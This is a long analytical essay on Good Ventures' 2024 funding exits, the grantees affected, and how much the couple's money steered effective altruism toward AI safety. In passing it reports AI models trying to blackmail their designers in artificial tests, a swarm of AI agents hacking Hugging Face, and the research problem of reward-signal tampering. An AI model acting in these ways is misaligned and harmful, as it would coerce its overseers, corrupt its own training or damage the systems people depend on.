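A shortage of attention is a good reason to drop a dozen small projects that each need explaining, but concerns about responsibility and reputation better explain how the exclusions worked in Lightcone's case. Lightcone reported that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a project that did almost any rationality community building, even if that was a fraction of the organisation's work and there was a strong case for the rest. Habryka called this a blacklist. Lightcone worked on AI safety, the cause that was supposed to be getting more of the couple's energy, and one more grant to a familiar organisation would have taken little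 of it. Moskovitz answered that he couldn't know every grantee or "divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise", so he had needed to cut in broad strokes.

Moskovitz's own account, which includes all of these motives, fits the pattern best. But its breadth gives it an advantage, since it could fit almost any cut and only he knows how convinced he was of a given cause. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one listener defended him by quoting his objections to the word "reputation". Another replied that he seemed to be describing what a good reputation provides, such as political influence and not having to defend oneself. That fairly describes several of the drawbacks he listed, but it leaves out his dislike of funding people he loathed, which he would presumably have felt even if nobody had found out.

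The donors' preferences decided the withdrawal from these areas, not a finding that the work did little good. Wild Animal Initiative wrote that several sources had assured it that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective. Moskovitz was open about his reasons. He wrote that he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than go on as before, and that he wanted to be rid of responsibility for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if its expected benefits seemed to outweigh its expected harms.

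### What happened to the grantees

The withdrawal cut Good Ventures' giving by less than 5 per cent, but some grantees faced a much larger cut to their income. Several said they depended on the foundation for at least half of it. The Navigation Fund, a foundation launched in 2023, made a non-binding commitment to fund most of them to the end of 2026.

| Grantee | What it was losing | What replaced it |
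|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About $2 million a year, roughly half its budget, once its existing grant ended in June 2026 | About $1 million from the Navigation Fund for the second half of 2026 |
| New York University's wild animal programme | Support after August 2025 | About $200,000 a year from the Navigation Fund for a year and a half |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80 to 90 per cent of its funding, from the end of 2025 | The Navigation Fund, for about a year |
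| Rethink Priorities, a research organisation | Support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals | The Navigation Fund, for insect welfare only |

In late 2024, Rethink Priorities had no secure funding for its other invertebrate and wild animal projects, and it probably lost funding for research on digital minds as well. Wild Animal Initiative was in financial trouble even before the announcement, because its income from donors other than Open Philanthropy had fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023. In late 2024 it expected to cut its grants to academic researchers by 50 to 80 per cent, and thought it would probably have to cut its budget from about $4 million to about $2.4 million.

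It did considerably better than that. Wild Animal Initiative's *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* (2025) gives a budget of $3.77 million for 2025 and a target of $4.1 million for 2026, of which it still had to raise $267,000. It had also won its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism. In June 2026 it chose 13 research projects from 400 proposals, according to Charity Navigator's *Animal Welfare Fund*. But the Navigation Fund's commitment runs only to the end of 2026, and in late 2024 Wild Animal Initiative thought the fund would more likely than not have stopped paying by 2028.

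Lightcone has survived by asking the public for money. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* sought about $2 million for another year of operations.

The harm to people who never applied for a grant is harder to measure. Habryka wrote that several organisations had received strong hints that they might lose all their funding if they started work in an excluded area. He added that multiple Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that the rule worked roughly like this. Such an organisation has a reason to avoid the excluded subjects even in work that Good Ventures isn't paying for. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that Moskovitz's decisions had caused a "chilling effect", and wrote that he hadn't intended one and would try to reduce it.

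### The partial reversal

Other donors began funding work on digital minds first. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, started a programme of fellowships and grants on AI consciousness with the Navigation Fund and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025), which announced the programme, noted that the subject was becoming more respectable. Anthropic had devoted 22 of the 123 pages of its report on the Claude 4 models to whether those models might matter morally.

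On 1 October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was open to supporting digital minds work again. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants and a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy and futurism, case by case. He didn't think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy could by then send many of these projects to other donors.

The reversal fits what Moskovitz had said about digital minds the year before. He wrote that AI systems were within his circle of moral concern, that the work needed little money, and that he hoped another funder would take it on and do the explaining that went with it. By late 2025 other funders had done so. But the reversal also fits Habryka's theory, because a subject is less embarrassing to fund when a leading AI company discusses it in its own reports.

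Berger did not mention wild animals, invertebrates, genetic engineering or the rationality community. Wild Animal Initiative confirmed shortly afterwards that Open Philanthropy no longer funded its field. The areas that Good Ventures reopened all had some connection with AI or the long-run future. It did not reopen insect welfare, the only area whose exclusion Moskovitz had explained by his own lack of conviction.

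The pause on new causes was looser than it had sounded. Coefficient Giving launched two new funds in 2025, one of them to speed up economic growth in poorer countries, though by then other donors were supplying a growing share of its money. In March 2026 Berger wrote that he didn't want the organisation to lose its willingness to bet on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. Digital minds research continued to attract money from other funders, including Longview, which invited a second round of applications that summer (*New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, 2026). Good Ventures' largest new commitment of the year, the billions that Reid announced in November, went to global health, which the couple had supported from the start.

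## How far one funder steered effective altruism toward AI

In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna overruled their advisers on a small part of their giving. The growth of their AI grants, which the advisers expected to reach about $1 billion in 2026, is a much bigger change. The donors may have driven that growth too, but their 2024 decision doesn't show that they did.

### Three explanations

Coefficient Giving's leaders believe that their organisation recognised the danger early and that events have proved it right. Berger, once a sceptic, told Smith that the early bets on AI "have aged really well". In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two outside groups to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient had helped to start and had given $36 million the previous November. On this account, the couple's main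 contribution was to listen to their advisers, who proposed AI before either of them felt strongly about it, and other donors who trusted the same research would have made much the same choices.

Habryka and some other insiders think the donors' preferences decide which work can exist. Good Ventures rarely refuses a finished recommendation, but they think that proves little, because staff and grantees learn what it won't pay for and stop proposing it. Habryka wrote that until late 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff told him it would be extraordinary for the organisation to reject a grant that most of them thought far better than average. He said that after the exits they could no longer make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, which he called a "huge" change. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but said "huge" was a matter of judgment. Habryka also expects the staff's estimates to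 become less accurate wherever the donors have strong feelings, because advisers can't keep disagreeing with their main client. If he is right, agreement between the couple and their advisers is weak evidence that the advisers set the direction.

Critics outside the movement say that money from a few donors built both the AI safety field and the alarm about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology culture, has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Bankman-Fried. Fortune reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her work in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation,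 a German political foundation, likewise argues that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically". This could be true even if everyone involved is sincere. A donor can pay for a training course whose graduates join think tanks that brief journalists and legislators. To an outsider, this looks like many independent experts agreeing, although the same donor paid for most of them.

### Who moved first

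In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued for making AI a priority. He was moderately confident that the chance of someone developing "transformative AI" within 20 years was at least 10 per cent, but highly confident only that it was at least 1 per cent. By transformative AI he meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the stakes were high enough, compared with those of the American policy causes Open Philanthropy had taken on, to more than make up for a 90 per cent chance that the work would not matter within 20 years.

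Karnofsky had long considered AI important and neglected, and his main doubt was whether anyone could do anything useful about it yet. He had assumed that transformative AI would look so different from existing systems that early research would be wasted. He changed his mind partly because he now took seriously the possibility that it would arrive within 20 years, and partly because researchers had shown him problems worth working on straight away. One was how to ensure that a system that learns from rewards doesn't tamper with its reward signal. He planned to put more of his senior colleagues' time into AI that year than into any other cause, though not necessarily more money.

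The advisers therefore acted years before Moskovitz or Tuna was convinced, and they relied more on judgment than on evidence. Karnofsky wrote that the risks did not apply to the AI systems of the time, that much of his reasoning was highly debatable, and that a catastrophic accident was not likely overall. Most of the evidence came later. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites GPT-5, which had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse, and models that had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests.

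Effective altruists had also taken up AI risk before Open Philanthropy made it a priority. Karnofsky noted that most of the few organisations then working on it already had ties to the movement. In the EA Survey, a regular poll of the movement's members, global poverty was the most popular single cause throughout the 2010s, while support for work on AI rose. The rise coincided with the grants, but the grants may not have caused it, because members and grantmakers were reading the same arguments and watching the same technology. A better test would be to follow individual members over several years and compare those whose jobs depended on Open Philanthropy's recommendations with the rest.

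### The couple's share of the money

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt attributed about $2.03 billion of $2.88 billion in AI safety funding, or 70 per cent, to the couple's philanthropy. That share is hard to interpret because she added projected spending to past grants. As a hypothetical example, if the couple had not yet paid $1 billion of their total and all the other funders had already paid theirs, the couple's share of past funding would be 55 per cent, which would still make them the largest funder by a wide margin.

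Other political critics use larger numbers. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. This is twice Weiss-Blatt's figure, even though hers includes money not yet spent. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, so the $5.9 billion probably includes a good deal of money for malaria, animals and other work unrelated to AI.

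Coefficient wrote in 2025 that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. It gave no percentage, but it estimated that donors spent about 20 times as much on limiting climate change, some $9 billion to $15 billion a year. That implies a total of roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Outsiders can't easily work out how much of this came from the couple, because Open Philanthropy's public database generally left out grants it had recommended to other donors. Counts based on the database therefore tend to overstate Good Ventures' share.

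The split between causes has changed a lot from year to year. In 2024, Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommendations, down from $155 million for these and related grants the year before. It also committed about $50 million to technical research on AI safety, which was only one part of its AI work. For 2026, however, Good Ventures and its advisers planned about $1 billion each for GiveWell's recommendations and AI, so the 2024 figures alone don't show that AI was crowding out malaria. The 2026 plans would use up the $2 billion that Coefficient was on track to give, leaving nothing for farm animals or scientific research, so at least one of the figures must be approximate. By 30 November, Reid reported, Good Ventures and its advisers had funded only $373 million of the year's GiveWell grants.

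A yearly table of payments by donor and by cause, including the grants that Coefficient recommends to others, would settle most of this.

### The size of the AI budget

A funder can steer a movement by deciding how much money a cause gets, choosing which work within the cause to support, and attracting people and ideas to it. The couple's influence has differed across these three.

The 2024 exits had almost no effect on the size of the AI budget. If Good Ventures gives $600 million a year, the figure Habryka used in late 2024, the exits freed less than $30 million. The animal welfare part of that money stayed in animal welfare. Even if the couple had moved the whole sum to AI, it would have been less than 3 per cent of the $1 billion that their advisers expected to move in 2026.

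For a time, the advisers held the AI budget down. Berger wrote that the $50 million for technical research in 2024 was too little. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and his organisation's disappointment with its earlier technical grants, and said it had been slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more productive. In the same review he called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI. If the couple had been pressing the advisers to spend more, the advisers would not have behaved this way. But the couple did not simply follow advice, since Moskovitz said in 2023 that they took part in decisions about the overall balance. Comparing the AI budget the advisers proposed each year with the one the couple approved would show how much the couple changed it.

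### The choice of work within AI

The donors' preferences matter more here. Coefficient said in 2025 that it could typically offer other donors AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' least effective ones. Good Ventures would have funded those better opportunities first if it had been willing and able to fund everything. The gap is therefore a rough measure of how much its limits reduced the effectiveness of its giving, although Coefficient was seeking new donors at the time and had a reason to make their prospects look good.

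The couple's tastes explain only part of the gap. Conservative policy groups have more influence if their donors are recognisably conservative, and European groups if their donors are European. Many grantees also want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their income. Such a group can accept another dollar from the foundation only after raising about a dollar elsewhere. Good Ventures' size can therefore stop it from funding work it likes.

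Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised, and that the others declined most of the team's recommendations. Narrow preferences are normal for a donor, but Good Ventures' preferences affect the field more because few others can replace its money. To find out how much work its veto has prevented, an outsider would need a list of the AI grants that staff wanted to recommend but didn't, with the reason for each. Berger's concession about the organisation's most valuable grants suggests that there were more than a few.

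### Careers and ideas

Coefficient Giving's money has also drawn people into the field. MATS, a research training programme, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact, another grantee, had trained more than 4,500 people through its online courses by October 2025. In 2026 Coefficient began looking for founders as well. In *Project Tailwind*, it invites people to start ambitious AI safety projects and tells them that there are critical problems "that no one owns".

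Many of these people were probably worried about AI before they applied, and some would have entered the field without help. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one could show how much difference the programmes made. If most of the rejected applicants also ended up in AI safety, the alumni figures overstate the training's effect.

Effective altruists disagree about whether the money has also made it harder to doubt the importance of AI. One forum user described "massive social pressure" within the movement to take the danger seriously, and thought some people who privately considered it nonsense were too polite to say so. Another, who disagrees with much of the movement's thinking about AI, said people had mostly ignored his arguments but had not treated him unfairly. Muehlhauser said his organisation had funded people who doubted that AI posed catastrophic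 risks at all, and that its grantees sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. A funder that wanted a single message would have chosen different grantees, though nearly all of these have helped make AI risk a subject of debate.

Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the public's distrust goes further than this evidence supports. The Naumann Foundation's main example of political influence is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, but the governor vetoed it. Berger wrote that politicians were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, that a well-organised lobby against regulation had emerged, and that safety advocates might have provoked some of the backlash by overreaching. Karnofsky anticipated part of the critics' complaint in 2016, when he thought that publicity about the risks had already contributed to inaccurate reporting and could lead to premature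 regulation.

The critics' argument is stronger when it comes to expertise. Coefficient's grantees built Cybench and LAB-Bench, which testers use to check new models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. The same donor has paid for the warnings and for some of the tests that appear to confirm them. That is a good reason to want other sponsors for some of the testing, though it doesn't make the results wrong, since other researchers can repeat the tests. Pollsters could check whether public distrust rose after large grants or after new models and accidents, and whether it rose as much in countries where the couple fund very little.

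### Power without formal control

Moskovitz doesn't think he controls effective altruism. During the 2024 argument he wrote that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources", not from any formal authority over Open Philanthropy. He added that this was true only of the "weird" causes. He offered to leave the board or enlarge it to dilute his vote, and said he had never wanted his foundation to dominate the movement.

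Moskovitz is largely right that the couple's power comes from their money rather than their board seats. He and Tuna hold half the seats on each of Coefficient's boards, so they can block a majority but can't form one on their own. If both resigned, Good Ventures would still supply most of the money and decide what to pay for. After the couple stopped funding work on digital minds, other funders took it up and the couple's refusal mattered much less, which also supports his view.

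But relying on a single donor gives him power whether or not he wants it. When Berger announced the exits, he warned that so much reliance on one funder was a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. Habryka accused Open Philanthropy of helping to create this dependence. He had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, and on Lightspeed Grants, which he designed to attract more large donors. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to support either project and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them.

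Another forum user replied that Tallinn could pay for his own fund, and that a fund with Good Ventures' money in it would hardly be independent of Good Ventures. Habryka answered that he had wanted help only with development and running costs, but conceded that leaving these to Tallinn was not a crazy decision. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that staff might have discouraged such efforts, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. He explained that when Bankman-Fried's foundation appeared, a variety of funders had seemed to be on its way. The movement's leaders had made the same mistake more widely. One commenter regretted having advised people against "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate.

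If Habryka's account is accurate, decisions by the couple's own advisers partly caused the lack of other donors, which weakens Moskovitz's defence. The correspondence about Lightspeed Grants would show whether staff discouraged a rival or just turned down a proposal they thought was poor.

Moskovitz wrote that there was no objective "view from EA" for him to defy, only a jumble of opinions and personalities. He could not choose the community's norms, he said, but "I can control whether I fuel it". He refused to explain individual decisions because he felt that every detail gave people something new to attack, and said he would "choose to be less legible instead". This is understandable in a donor who had spent hours answering complaints, but it makes it harder for people to plan their careers. As one forum user pointed out, someone who learns that the dominant funder will never support a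 subject may decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working on it. The couple don't need the movement's permission to stop funding something, but if they keep their limits vague, people will avoid more work than the couple object to.

### What other donors would have done

In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no private funder of AI safety on a similar scale except Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI. Without Good Ventures, the field would almost certainly have grown more slowly. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", though that support did not necessarily have to come from Good Ventures. Tallinn and Buterin have also given, and Habryka believes they were first attracted by the strange ideas that Good Ventures later stopped funding. By 2025 the couple were no longer always the first to fund new work. Coefficient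 admitted that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been backing technical work before Coefficient scaled up its own funding.

Far more money may now be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, which were worth $112 billion at the price of its November 2026 share sale. Giving 1 per cent of that to AI safety in a year would exceed what Coefficient expected to move from Good Ventures to AI in 2026. But Anthropic described the pledges in a filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not settled who will receive the money. Employees have pledged about $23 billion more in shares, by one estimate, and Anthropic will match their gifts with its own shares.

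Some of this money may go to causes that Good Ventures left. *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* (Woo) describes charities already courting AI employees, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the head of Wild Animal Initiative said he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animals. If that support arrives, the couple's veto will matter much less. However, Coefficient, which advises the couple, could gain influence because it is popular with Anthropic's executives. Berger said in a public discussion in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

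The new donors would also tie AI safety more closely to the fortunes of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are themselves heavily exposed to AI. One of the people Chen consulted replied that this may not matter much, since safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That argument is much weaker if share prices fall because of a price war or a financial crisis while the models keep improving.

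Coefficient has taken one step to separate its judgment from its investments. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it said that it would normally donate any shares it received from these investments to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would then profit from the companies Coefficient backs, and any proceeds would pay for mosquito nets instead of more AI grants. The policy covers future shares, not the Anthropic stake that the couple gave to an unnamed nonprofit, and it will produce no cash for some time.

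Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. Their first large grants will show whether donors with their own money and advisers choose the same AI work as Good Ventures.
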